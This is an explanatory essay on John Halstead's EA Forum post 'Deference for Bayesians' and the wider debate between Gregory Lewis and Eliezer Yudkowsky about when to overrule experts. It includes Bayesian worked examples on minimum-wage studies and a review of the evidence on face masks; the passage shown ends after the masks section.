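# John Halstead's "Deference for Bayesians" and the dispute over when to overrule experts

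## The case for deferring to experts, and Halstead's objection to its strong form

In February 2021 John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, published *Deference for Bayesians* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He recommends trusting experts on what the published studies show, but weighing those studies alongside theory, common sense and evidence from related fields.

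Effective altruism is a network of philanthropists and researchers who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar. It overlaps with the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong, whose best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. People in both groups like to reason from first principles about subjects that academics already study, such as minimum wages, nutrition, free will and quantum mechanics, and they often disagree with the experts. They have long argued among themselves about whether this is justified. Much of that argument goes back to a 2017 essay by Gregory Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, and Halstead's position is hard to understand without it.

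In one of Lewis's examples, you believe that the bins go out on Thursday, but when you leave for work on Tuesday you find every neighbour's bin on the pavement. Your credence in a claim is how probable you take it to be, from 0 to 1, and your prior is the credence in Thursday that you held before you saw the bins. A Bayesian holds that credences should be updated on all relevant evidence by the rules of probability, and that evidence includes the bins. The council's calendar is an object-level reason, one that bears on the question itself, while the bins only show what other people believe. If you change your mind because of the bins, without asking the neighbours for their reasons, you are deferring.

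An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a given question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely to be right. Epistemic modesty is the view that your credences should follow those of your peers and superiors rather than your own reading of the arguments. Contrarianism is a willingness to disagree confidently with the consensus of the relevant experts.

### Lewis's argument for modesty

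Hardly anyone would keep believing that bin day is Thursday if the whole street had put their bins out on another day. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) calls for much more deference than that. Lewis argues that on almost any question, your considered credence should be whatever an idealised consensus of experts implies, and your own conviction should count exactly as much as one other peer's.

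He starts with two perfect peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have argued at length, so each knows every consideration the other has, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so his credence should be 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver's policy would produce smaller errors than always leaning towards Adam or always towards Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their relative reliability. They can't see why they weigh the shape of the leaves so differently, and nothing indicates which of them is missing something, so both should also move to 0.6.

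Lewis rejects the natural objection that Adam throws away information by moving toward Beatrice's credence, because Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he saw when he looked at the leaves. A credence summarizes everything its holder takes to bear on the question. If Adam moves to 0.6 out of respect for Beatrice, then remembers how good the leaf evidence was and moves halfway back, to 0.7, he counts the leaves twice. He ends up where he would have been if he had given his own opinion three times the weight of hers.

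The gains grow with more people. Lewis compares brains to cheap thermometers, where repeated readings are more accurate than a single one. If each guess is the truth plus a random error of typical size σ, the average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n, so ten people cut the error to about a third and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This requires the errors to be independent, and experts' errors seldom are. If any two people's errors correlate at ρ, the error of the average cannot fall below σ√ρ, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.25, the average of millions of guesses is no more accurate than the average of four independent ones.

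Lewis also concedes that splitting the difference is only an approximation. He borrows a counterexample from Hal Finney, a software developer who wrote on these questions. Two coins have landed heads. You have seen one, a friend has seen the other, and each of you reports a credence of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but the right answer is 1, because either of you would have reported 0 after seeing a tail. Averaging fails here because each person has private evidence, and the two reports together convey more than either does alone. Adam and Beatrice have shared everything, so they avoid this problem. But Lewis wants the same rule to hold when they cannot talk and only learn each other's credences, and the rule looks weakest there. Even so, the example undermines averaging more than it undermines treating both reports equally, since you and your friend should still reach the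 same credence without either of you favouring your own report.

Most disagreements with experts are not between peers. Lewis compares the non-expert to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time. His working rule is therefore to find the plausible expert class for a question, believe what its members agree on, and hold no confident view where they disagree, whatever you make of the arguments yourself.

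People who resist deferring to experts usually say that the experts are biased or incompetent. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?", and thinks few can answer. Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but that only favours your judgement if your record is better. Ideology may distort their views, but it distorts amateurs' views too, and the professionals know more. Some biases affect only the experts. Drug companies want evidence that their products work, for example, and you may have no such stake. But that evidence is easier to get for a drug that does work, so even a corrupted process tends towards the truth and may still be more reliable than a well-read layman. And if you discredited every professional philosopher's views on consciousness, the relevant experts would then be the clever people outside universities who think hard about it, and they may not agree with you either.

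### Yudkowsky's case against it

The day before Lewis's essay appeared, Yudkowsky (2017) argued the opposite in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He begins with the stock market, where he is as deferential as Lewis would want. Thousands of well-paid people with large computers compete to find errors in Microsoft's share price, and anyone who finds one gets rich by correcting it, so an amateur who thinks he has spotted one should doubt himself first. Yudkowsky defers to the market because of this competition and reward, and many institutions have nothing similar.

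Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan. From reading Scott Sumner and other economics bloggers, he had concluded that the Bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars in growth. When a friend asked how he could possibly know, he pointed to incentives. The Bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. Traders who saw the mistake had already marked down Japanese shares, so nobody could make money from it, and no trade they made would change the Bank's policy. An error like that can go uncorrected for years even when people can see it. *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by Scott Aaronson, similarly argues that contrarianism can make sense where bad incentives stop even insiders who know better from acting on what they know.

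The Bank changed course soon afterwards under a new governor, and Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3% in real terms. A later post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes this part of the book. Readers who went over the figures in the discussion thought that Japan had not done especially well, and that policy had never become loose enough to generate inflation, in which case nobody ever tried what Yudkowsky favoured. These objections defeat his claim to have visibly beaten the Bank, but not his point about incentives. The example was also not a clean case of amateur against expert, since Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, as Yudkowsky notes. Sumner is an awkward ally too, because Lewis quotes him as holding that economists with unorthodox theories should argue for them, but that if one of them became dictator he ought to carry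 out the consensus policy.

Yudkowsky also develops a more theoretical complaint later in the book. A Bayesian has to use all the evidence. Under modesty, as he reconstructs it, you ask how reliable people are who think their own way of reasoning is good, but you may not consider how you actually reason, because a crackpot would also claim that his way of reasoning was special. He compares this to dreaming. If people are asleep a third of the time that they believe they are awake, then by the modest rule you should now give yourself a one in three chance of being asleep, however much evidence you have to the contrary. He also asks why modest people do not believe in God when most of humanity does.

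Lewis puts his credence in theism at 0.1. He largely discounts the believing majority, because people mostly pick up religion from one another and do not arrive at it independently. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but believers are more likely to enter that field. Better-informed people tend towards atheism, though Lewis does not go much lower than 0.1 because some believers are very able. The number looks reasonable, but reaching it took a good deal of judgement about which believers to count and why. Lewis admits that sorting experts in this way begins to resemble the personal weighing of arguments that modesty was supposed to replace.

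In the comments under his essay, Lewis reduced the anti-modest position to two claims. The apparent experts must do worse than a sensible outsider would on a fair number of questions, and outsiders must be able to tell reliably which questions those are. The first claim is useless without the second, as Yudkowsky knows. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that a sloppy thinker who looks for a broken institution will always find one, whether or not it is there.

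### The rationalists' track record

If outsiders can tell when to overrule experts, their results should show it, so the argument turned to Yudkowsky's own record. Rob Bensinger, defending him in the same thread, thought Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record and considered this good evidence against modesty. Lewis wanted to cite the same record as evidence for modesty, since he credited the rationalists with one big win, on AI, and little else. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's remark about his "amazing bet-losing capability" and contrasted him with the economist Bryan Caplan, who nearly always bets with the consensus and, by that commenter's account, had never lost. Yudkowsky is candid about some of his misses, including endorsing the journalist Gary Taubes's theories about obesity and losing money by betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

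Decision theory was one of the test cases. Yudkowsky and others had developed theories of rational choice that their admirers regard as a great advance. Lewis observed that hardly anyone outside the community agreed, although several academic decision theorists had seen the work. He reported that their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. They usually complained that the work lacked rigour. Bensinger replied that new ideas take decades to spread between fields, that the philosopher Gary Drescher had reached similar conclusions largely on his own, and that better technical papers had only just come out. Halstead sides with the academics, and in a comment under *Deference for Bayesians* he cites Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take just a closed box, or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in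 the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second one. Rationalists think you should obviously take only the closed box. Halstead thinks they are wrong, and says most decision theorists agree with him.

The commenters also discussed quantum mechanics. Rationalists tend to be confident of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Lewis had heard experts dismiss their arguments as crude, but another commenter had talked to physicists and come away with a different impression. After a commenter quoted Carl Shulman against Bensinger's claim about Yudkowsky's record, Shulman joined in to explain his own view. He thought Yudkowsky had studied this question carefully. In Shulman's view, the physicists' arguments are public, and those who reject many worlds do not claim to have some obscure further reason.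 He also thought that several of the rival interpretations either amount to many worlds under another name or don't specify what is real, which leaves less expert disagreement to explain than a count of physicists' positions suggests. Shulman had not seen Yudkowsky study nutrition as carefully. Overall, he thought Yudkowsky had some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions fail.

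Lewis conceded that no decisive answer to questions like these is near, so the experts' disdain fits a diseased field about as well as it fits an overconfident community. Both sides were also arguing from a few remembered cases, which don't settle much. A reader of Yudkowsky's suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, where the organisers keep score, but even a good score would leave room for dispute. In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell (2023) considers giving effective altruists' opinions extra weight because their unusual beliefs have done well in the past. He also raises an objection from epistemic modesty, which is that outsiders can see the same record, so it is unclear why you should trust your own estimate of how much it proves over theirs. Halstead accepts Lewis's gloomy view of the rationalists' record and says he largely agrees with the direction and spirit of Lewis's essay,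 but he objects to one part of its argument.

### The homeopath and the sleeping pills

That quarrel began in the 2017 comments, where Halstead pointed out that you could accept everything Lewis said about peers and remain as stubborn as ever by deciding that anyone who disagreed with you was not a peer. He was at least partly serious. Many able philosophers accept supervaluationism, the view that a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. On this view, "he is bald or he is not bald" can be true of a man even when neither half is. Halstead finds this extremely implausible and thinks he can say where the argument fails. He asks why he should not then conclude that supervaluationists, however clever, are less reliable than he is about vagueness.

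He also argued that learning someone has got an easy question wrong must lower your trust in their answer to that question, even if you learn nothing else about them, since everybody agrees that it lowers your trust in them on the next one.

Lewis disagreed. He said that if supervaluationism were the consensus among specialists, you should become a supervaluationist, even if the view looked false to you. He asked Halstead to consider a crank who is convinced that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers, and who infers that mathematicians are fools because they disagree with him. If you trust people less because they disagree with you, you lock in whatever mistakes you started with. It is better to lower your confidence in the reasons that led you to disagree, and Lewis thought that people who do this would predictably do better than people who downgrade those who disagree with them.

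Halstead returned to the question in his own post, *How modest should you be?*, published on 28 December 2020 according to *Epistemic deference*, the EA Forum's topic page on the subject. There he argues against what he calls the Object-level Reasons Restriction, under which you may not use your own impression of the arguments about a question to judge how reliable other people are on that question. This is Halstead's reading of Lewis, who never stated it as a formal rule, but it fits what Lewis had said in the comments.

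Halstead imagines that you want to know whether sleeping pills work. Lewis lets you exclude known homeopaths from your panel of advisers, because general competence in medicine matters and he allows you to consider it. So you pick Geoff and Hilda, who seem equally sound. Then Geoff starts making homeopathic arguments about sleeping pills. Under the restriction, you have to keep treating him as Hilda's equal, although the same arguments about any other medicine would have kept him off the panel. Halstead sees no reason for this asymmetry, and for a Bayesian there is none, because Geoff's arguments can be strong evidence about his reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you were 90% sure he was reliable, and that 1% of reliable advisers and 20% of unreliable ones would argue this way. Your credence in his reliability should now be (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about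 0.31.

Halstead thinks this is not just egoism, a way of favouring your own beliefs because they are yours. Using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch, he argues that you demote Geoff because his reasoning is bad, not because you believe it is bad. You can check this by imagining a case in which you believe his reasoning is bad but are mistaken. You would agree that in that case Geoff should not be demoted.

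This defence answers the charge of egoism but not the problem of entrenchment, because the crank passes the same test. He too would agree that mathematicians should keep their standing if he turned out to be wrong about the real numbers. Halstead replies that the crank's problem is bad reasoning, which no rule about peers will fix, and that someone who dismisses trade economists usually does not understand the case for trade. That is a fair point, but Lewis is offering a policy to people who cannot tell from the inside whether they are the crank, and they cannot follow the advice to "demote only when you are right".

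The crank can run the same calculation on a mathematician that Halstead runs on Geoff. His formula is right, but he wrongly assumes that reliable people seldom argue as the mathematician does. In Geoff's case, you don't have to rely on your own judgment for that assumption, because nearly all medical experts support it. A commenter on Halstead's post made nearly this point, arguing that we know homeopathy is hopeless largely through expert consensus, so a modest person could demote Geoff by deferring to a different set of experts. The homeopath example therefore refutes the restriction as a blanket rule, but it gives much less support to someone whose only reason for demoting an expert is their own reading of the arguments. Supervaluationism would be such a case, and Halstead's confidence there is much harder to share.

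Lewis's position also has a gap. He compares always demoting those who disagree with never demoting them, but Halstead proposes neither. Shulman noticed this in 2017, remarking that judging who counts as a peer often requires examining the arguments themselves. Lewis does something close to this when he discounts philosophers of religion. Demoting selectively could beat both extremes, provided that people select well, which is the second of the two claims Lewis had asked Yudkowsky to support.

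Halstead sets a high standard for overruling experts. He points to the economist David Roodman, who reviewed the research on whether saving lives lowers birth rates, rejected whole classes of studies because of their methods, and relied on what the better ones found. Few people do that much work before overruling anyone. Halstead's example of continental philosophy is more doubtful. He would give philosophers such as Hegel and Foucault far less weight than analytic ones, perhaps close to none, because he thinks their obscurity hides a lack of substance. He says that they look like experts to outsiders and that it takes some knowledge of philosophy to see the problem. A commenter who knew the tradition replied that the prose is difficult because it tries not to oversimplify. No wider consensus supports discounting these philosophers, as one does with homeopaths, so a reader without the training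 has to choose which philosophers to believe.

In the same post, Halstead briefly suggests that Bayesians should often not defer to experts who do not reason as Bayesians, and mentions the early official scepticism about face masks as an example. Less than seven weeks later, he expanded this idea into a separate post.

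## What "Deference for Bayesians" argues, and the replies to it

Halstead had raised the idea four months before *Deference for Bayesians*. In *Bayesianism vs scientism*, a post on his own blog, Halstead (2020) regretted a split among rationalists between Bayesians and believers in scientism. By February 2021 he was criticizing people who produce knowledge for a living, in universities, think tanks, foundations and the media, rather than other rationalists. He now called the fault "myopic empiricism", a politer term he took from Bryan Caplan, which means judging a question almost only by the published studies on it.

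Halstead argues that many experts break the Bayesian rule of using all the relevant evidence, because they give too little weight to theory, common sense and findings from neighbouring fields. The studies they rely on instead are often poor. In the replication crisis, researchers repeated well-known studies in psychology, medicine and economics and often failed to get the same results. Researchers can also analyse their data in many ways and report the ones that worked. Much research aims at statistical significance, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, whereas a Bayesian wants to know how probable the effect is. A verdict from these experts therefore rests on weak evidence and leaves out evidence that an informed Bayesian has. Halstead advises trusting them about the studies but forming the overall judgement yourself.

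A lot depends on what "leaves out" means here. An expert might not know something, or might know it and give it no weight. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. He normally adopts his weather forecaster's credence in rain as his own. But suppose that he has secretly been seeding the clouds and she, unaware of this, puts rain at 5%. If he still trusts her judgement, he should believe what she would believe if he told her. Write P for your credences, P′ for hers and X for what you know and she doesn't:

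P(rain | her credences are P′) = P′(rain | X)

This formula is no help if the forecaster is drunk. She may then have all the facts and respond to them badly.

Halstead's experts are more like the drunk forecaster than the uninformed one. Economists teach first-year students that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and epidemiologists know that droplets carry the coronavirus, so an outsider has little to tell them. Halstead must mean that they give too little weight to what they know, and that is a criticism of their judgement. Elga offers no general method for grading an adviser's judgement, which he calls a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter".

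One commenter under Halstead's post offered a kinder explanation. Academics need evidence that other people can easily trust, so they cite journal articles and leave out common sense. This is a good habit when they are producing data and causes trouble only when they give practical advice the same way. On this account, their judgement may be fine, and readers should treat their public statements as summaries of the literature. Another commenter doubted that academic work is easier to trust. Few laypeople can follow the statistics, this commenter argued, and researchers often don't share their data, whereas people who disagreed with Halstead easily found the step in his argument that they rejected.

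### A 98% prior and a null study

Halstead worked through an example in the comments. The claim is that minimum wages reduce demand for labour, meaning the amount of work that employers want to buy, and his prior is 98%. He then reads one observational study that finds no effect, a null result. He supposes that such a study has a 30% chance of a null result if the effect is real and a 70% chance if it isn't. His credence afterwards is

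(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.955

So the study lowers his confidence from 98% to 95.5%. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 30%. The two agree about the quality of the study and differ only in what they believed before reading it.

Halstead stops there, but his numbers can be extended to more studies. A credence of 98% is odds of 49 to 1, and each null study multiplies the odds by 3/7. If the studies are independent, two of them leave him at 90%, three at 79%, four at 62% and five at 41%. A person with a prior of 70% falls to 50% after just one. A strong prior keeps one bad study from changing your mind, but after five null results even Halstead would think the effect probably doesn't exist.

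He can resist this if the studies share a flaw. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the usual method cannot detect the effect, so that studies come out null 70% of the time whatever the truth is. Otherwise, the method misses a real effect only 20% of the time. A single study still has a 30% chance of missing a real effect (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3), so it is exactly as informative as before. But a second null result now adds much less to the first, since the same flaw may explain both.

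| Null studies | Prior 98%, independent studies | Prior 70%, independent studies | Prior 98%, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 50% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| 3 | 79% | 16% | 91% |
| 4 | 62% | 7% | 91% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% | 91% |

If the studies might all share a flaw, no number of further null studies would bring him below 90%. For the same mathematical reason, you can learn only so much from a crowd of experts whose errors correlate.

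Halstead seems to think the studies share flaws. He complains that they use noisy data and look at wage increases of only a few dollars, and says he would expect many null results even if a $3 increase had a small negative effect. If so, 30% is too low for his argument as the chance of a null result when the effect is real. If that chance is 60%, five independent null studies only lower his confidence from 98% to 96%.

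However, a study too weak to detect a small effect may still be good evidence against a large one. In a 2015 discussion on Econlib, an economics site, Daniel Kuehn pointed out that people who doubt that minimum wages eliminate many jobs are not, as far as he knew, denying the law of demand. Halstead's 98% is his credence that minimum wages reduce employment at all. He could keep it after reading many null studies and still have to become much less confident that the reduction is large, and whether it is large is what a government choosing a minimum wage most needs to know.

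Halstead also thinks most studies do find an effect, so he denies that the literature is a run of null results. With his numbers, a positive study multiplies the odds by 7/3 and exactly cancels a null study, so an evenly divided literature would return him to his prior of 98%. He says a reader who took in all the research would probably end up back at the prior, and that this is why more research on the question is worth so little.

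The calculation also goes wrong if the expert has already done it. Suppose an economist also starts at 98% (49 to 1), reads two null studies and tells you that her credence is now 90% (9 to 1). If you assume that she ignored theory, you will treat her 9 to 1 as the evidence from the studies alone and multiply it by your own 49 to 1. That gives 441 to 1, or 99.8%, so you become more confident of the claim after two studies that count against it. This is the same double counting as when Adam remembers how good the leaf evidence was. Halstead's evidence that economists neglect theory is that many of them cited studies when explaining their answers to a poll, but they may well have given theory some weight too.

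### Whether an amateur can have a 98% prior

A commenter called the 98% "extremely unreasonable". The commenter argued that someone might reach that confidence after studying the theory thoroughly, including all the credible objections, and debating at length with experts who disagreed. But an amateur with a basic grasp of the subject could not reasonably think that doing the rest of that work had less than a 2% chance of changing their mind. The commenter added that even physicists have had theories with large blind spots, and that economic theory is much less reliable than physics.

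The figure should be 4% rather than 2%, but the objection still holds. Elga discusses the Reflection Principle, which treats your future self as an adviser. If you trust your later judgement and won't forget anything, your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each is. A credence of 98% therefore allows at most a 4% chance that a full study of the subject would bring you down to 50% or lower, which is a strong claim to make about a literature you haven't read. If the chance were any higher, the average would be below 98% even if every other outcome left you certain.

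Halstead replied that 98% was too low. He would expect a legal minimum price to reduce demand for more than 99% of goods. He thought labour could be an exception only if employers had monopsony power, the power a buyer has when sellers have few other buyers, and he said they obviously didn't. He also cited evidence on immigration and unemployment that he thought was hard to reconcile with the view that minimum wages are harmless.

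But economists argue about labour because it may be one of the exceptions, so the record of ordinary goods is weaker evidence about it than Halstead suggests. His commenters also thought of exceptions fairly quickly. If people prefer to work close to home, the local shop has some power over wages. Better pay can make workers more productive, and a firm that has never tried it may not know this. Managers may be reluctant to sack people, or may keep believing that the work needs a certain number of staff. In a discussion published by the Hoover Institution (2026), a speaker describes models in which people move between jobs in response to wages more slowly than economists tend to think. None of this shows that minimum wages are harmless, but it is hard to put the combined probability of these possibilities below 2%.

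Asked what would change his mind, Halstead said he would find it very hard to update, but might do so if an extremely well run randomised trial of a $10 increase in the minimum wage found no effect. The arithmetic supports this. To lower the probability of an effect from 98% to 50%, a study would have to be 49 times more likely to find no effect if there is none than if there is one, and the ratio for the observational study in his example is only 2.3. He also admitted that almost everyone he had ever tried to convince on the subject remained unmoved.

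He thought this part of the discussion was focusing too much on the example. His general point was that ignoring your prior entirely is a mistake. That is true, and would still be true if your prior were 70%, but then a single null study would leave you undecided and you would not disagree with the experts.

### Strevens and the success of science

One commenter cited the philosopher Michael Strevens, who argues that what Halstead calls myopic empiricism is what made science so effective. The commenter also worried that most readers, if invited to put more weight on theory and common sense, would use that freedom to believe what they already wanted to believe.

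Halstead called this a great counterpoint. He accepted that the narrow rule seems to have driven physicists to do useful experiments they might otherwise have skipped. In other fields he saw a lot of wasted effort, and he thought it plausible that most spending on social science achieves nothing. He also argued that nobody can follow the rule consistently. If only studies count, a trial of one kind of mask in the United States in 2020 gives you no reason to expect any particular result from another kind in Manchester in 2021. To apply the result there, you need some theory of how masks work. So the only question is how much theory to use, and Halstead would like scientists to use more of it and be openly Bayesian.

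The commenter agreed that some theory is unavoidable but did not want more of it in published papers. The commenter thought that economics had improved by moving from deduction to careful measurement, and that forecasters do best when they start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Halstead thought that economists had given up important questions for trivial ones that they could answer cleanly. He accepted the use of base rates but pointed out that they often come from outside the study. For example, vaccines rarely stop working 22 days after the first dose, but you would not learn that from a trial that only tested a 21-day gap.

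Strevens and Halstead can both be right, because a rule that is good for scientists may be bad for their readers. If journals accept only empirical evidence, scientists have to collect some, and everyone benefits. A reader who adopts the same rule collects no new evidence and ignores part of what they know. Strevens's essay appeared under a title that describes the rule as an "irrational constraint", which suggests he would not recommend it for forming beliefs.

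The worry about motivated reasoning is harder to answer, and the commenter wanted experiments to settle it. The commenter said that experts are not great forecasters but are fairly good at predicting which studies in their own field will replicate. This partly supports Halstead, since an expert who can tell that a published result won't hold up must be using something besides the result. But it also suggests that experts have and use this extra knowledge, which counts against his claim that they rely almost entirely on what their colleagues publish.

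### What makes someone a Bayesian

Another commenter was unsure what Halstead meant by "Bayesian". It would be easy to define the word afterwards so that it covers only the reasoning you like. If it means explicitly updating on every question, then most superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, probably don't qualify. Someone else suggested that a Bayesian is someone who counts anything that can change beliefs as evidence, but admitted that everyone already does this.

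Halstead answered that he was asking what a person who accepts Bayesianism should do, given what the experts believe. He wasn't recommending the rationalists, and he didn't think they were more accurate than the usual experts. He said the experts in his examples had made the specific mistake of leaving out their priors. That gives the word a meaning that doesn't depend on who turns out to be right. It's still hard for outsiders to apply, because an expert who ignored theory and one who considered it but found the data more convincing may publish the same sentence.

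The commenter who had asked about the word agreed with about 80% of the post, but did not think myopic empiricism was experts' worst fault. Motivated reasoning, publication bias, bad statistics and lying might all matter more. Many surveys of experts early in the pandemic did worse than simple linear extrapolation, which is hard to blame on too much respect for data. People also pick the wrong experts. An American who followed the US health authorities on masks, rather than those of China, Japan or South Korea, had probably never thought about which to follow.

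Publication bias and selective analysis, both on this list, support Halstead's argument. They are among his reasons for distrusting published studies, and they most mislead people who rely on those studies alone. But his strategy doesn't address the choice of experts, so it doesn't help someone who has asked the wrong authority what the studies show.

Several readers wanted to know when to use the strategy. One accepted the examples of masks and vaccine doses but thought that intuition often fails because the truth is more complicated, and said the post didn't help to tell the two kinds of case apart. Halstead thought no one could or should give a general rule. He said that Bayesianism is the true theory and that applying it properly requires knowing all the relevant information from different fields. Another commenter proposed disagreeing strongly only where you can point to a particular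 claim by the experts that is demonstrably wrong by Bayesian standards. Halstead thought he had done this, and named the claim that only the empirical evidence matters for beliefs about the minimum wage. But the economists he quotes in the post don't say that; he attributes it to them because of what they cite.

### Deferring to epistemologists instead

Halstead ends the post by suggesting that his approach "does not obviously violate epistemic modesty". He argues that experts on a subject are often not experts on epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), so they have no special authority on whether Bayesianism is true. In the comments, he narrowed his complaint to certain groups of experts with the wrong epistemology and agreed that the median expert might have got some of his cases right. Lewis could accept much of this, since he also lets you choose experts by their general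 competence.

A modest person would then ask the epistemologists, and they don't clearly recommend Halstead's strategy. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, considers policymakers who know little about a subject and hear from scientists who study it. An orthodox Bayesian treats the scientist's statement as more evidence, so the conclusion depends partly on the listener's own prior. Roussos finds it odd that someone who knows nothing about hurricanes should still give weight to their old opinion after hearing a reliable forecaster's. The orthodox method also requires a prior for every statement that any expert might make on any subject, which no real person has. He proposes that you adopt the expert's probability and adjust your other beliefs to fit. If a weather app gives a 60% chance of rain, you adopt that figure and then revise your estimate of how likely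 you are to be late.

Roussos still regards orthodox updating as the standard for ideal reasoners. His own method is for reports that give you no reason to doubt the expert, and it fails when experts contradict each other, because you would end up believing whoever spoke last. Halstead doubts the experts, and economists contradict each other about minimum wages, so he can fairly say that the method doesn't cover his case. But he can't claim that epistemologists in general support weighing a layperson's prior against an expert's verdict.

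Even if they all backed him, they could only tell him how to update. The 98% is a credence about labour markets, and the experts on those are economists. Halstead can reply that almost all economists shared his view before the 1990s, when some prominent studies failed to find the expected job losses. Under Elga's formula, someone who trusts the judgement of those earlier economists would adopt the credence the economists would have held if they had known about the later studies. Some of them did later read those studies and became less worried about minimum wages.

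## The post's seven examples and what later evidence shows

Halstead chose his seven examples to illustrate his thesis, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong, or how often an outsider with a strong prior would be. But they can be used to check the priors themselves. One commenter accepted masks and vaccine doses as examples, but thought that anyone who deferred to the expert consensus on lockdowns and nutrition would agree with Halstead anyway.

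### Masks and lockdowns

In early 2020, leading public health bodies did not advise healthy people to wear masks. Halstead's prior is that the virus travels in droplets from the nose and mouth, and a mask blocks droplets, so masks should reduce its spread even if some studies find no effect.

A commenter objected that the health bodies had never denied this. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised masks for people with respiratory symptoms. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said masks could help stop infected people from spreading the disease, and rejected them only for people without an infection. Many people who thought they disagreed with the experts were therefore disagreeing with the headlines. The official position was still flawed, because many infected people don't know they are infected, and they will only wear masks if everyone does. Another commenter found it suspicious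 that officials believed masks protected wearers in hospitals but saw insufficient evidence that they protected wearers elsewhere.

The WHO changed its advice on masks in June 2020. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the WHO had until then cited the lack of randomised trials in the community and the danger that masks would create a false sense of security. The first reason fits Halstead's diagnosis, but the second is a common-sense theory about behaviour, which is the kind of evidence he wants experts to use more.

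Abaluck and colleagues tested both. They enrolled 342,183 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages, and in half the villages they handed out free masks and promoted them in mosques and markets. Over eight weeks, 42.3% of people in those villages wore masks properly, against 13.3% in the others. Blood tests confirmed symptomatic infections in 0.68% of people in the mask villages and 0.76% in the others. After adjustment, the reduction was about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to almost nothing. Surgical masks reduced infections by 11%, while the result for cloth masks was compatible with no effect. People in the mask villages also kept their distance more often (29% against 24%), so the worry about false security was mistaken there. The distancing may also explain some of the 9% reduction.

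*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* disputes the result. Staff knew which villages had masks and ended up with more participants there. The trial's figures on symptoms imply about 175,000 people in the mask villages and 161,000 in the others, a 9% gap, as large as the reported effect. The figures also imply nearly equal numbers of confirmed infections, so the rate is lower in the mask villages mostly because more people were counted there. If the offer of masks drew in people who were already healthier, the benefit could be spurious. Using simpler tests, the re-analysis finds no statistically significant fall in infections.

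In a smaller Norwegian trial in 2023, half of 4,647 adults were asked to wear surgical masks in crowded public places for two weeks. Of those who wore them, 9% developed respiratory symptoms, compared with 12% of the others, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, and between 14% and 21% of each group dropped out. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect on self-reported covid, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

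The best-known verdict came from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. In *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) pooled nine trials with 276,917 participants and concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like or covid-like illness. The risk ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections it was 1.01, with a much wider interval.

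Many commentators took this to mean that masks don't work. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023) called that reading inaccurate and misleading. The trials tested programmes that encouraged people to wear masks, and in the Bangladeshi trial, the most heavily weighted, most people in the mask villages still didn't wear them. Cochrane sought changes to the review's summary, then dropped the request in June 2024. The review is also compatible with the Bangladeshi trial, since the trial's 9% reduction lies well inside the review's pooled interval.

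Some scientists had already made Halstead's complaint about an earlier version of the review. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* criticises that version for excluding all evidence on masks except 14 randomised trials, only one of which concerned the general public. *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections*, by Trisha Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues, draws on more than 100 reviews and re-analyses the disputed trials. In Oxford University's summary of that work, Greenhalgh calls masks a valuable tool. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* is more cautious, describing the efficacy of masks as well established in controlled settings but the evidence from everyday life as limited and mixed.

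Halstead's prior has held up better than the early official advice, at least about the direction of the effect. But his claim in February 2021 that later research had confirmed it was premature. The results of the Bangladeshi trial were not yet out, and the only published randomised trial of masks against covid, from Denmark, was inconclusive. Experts who said that good evidence was missing were right, but they were wrong to treat its absence as a reason not to recommend masks, which were cheap and probably helped.

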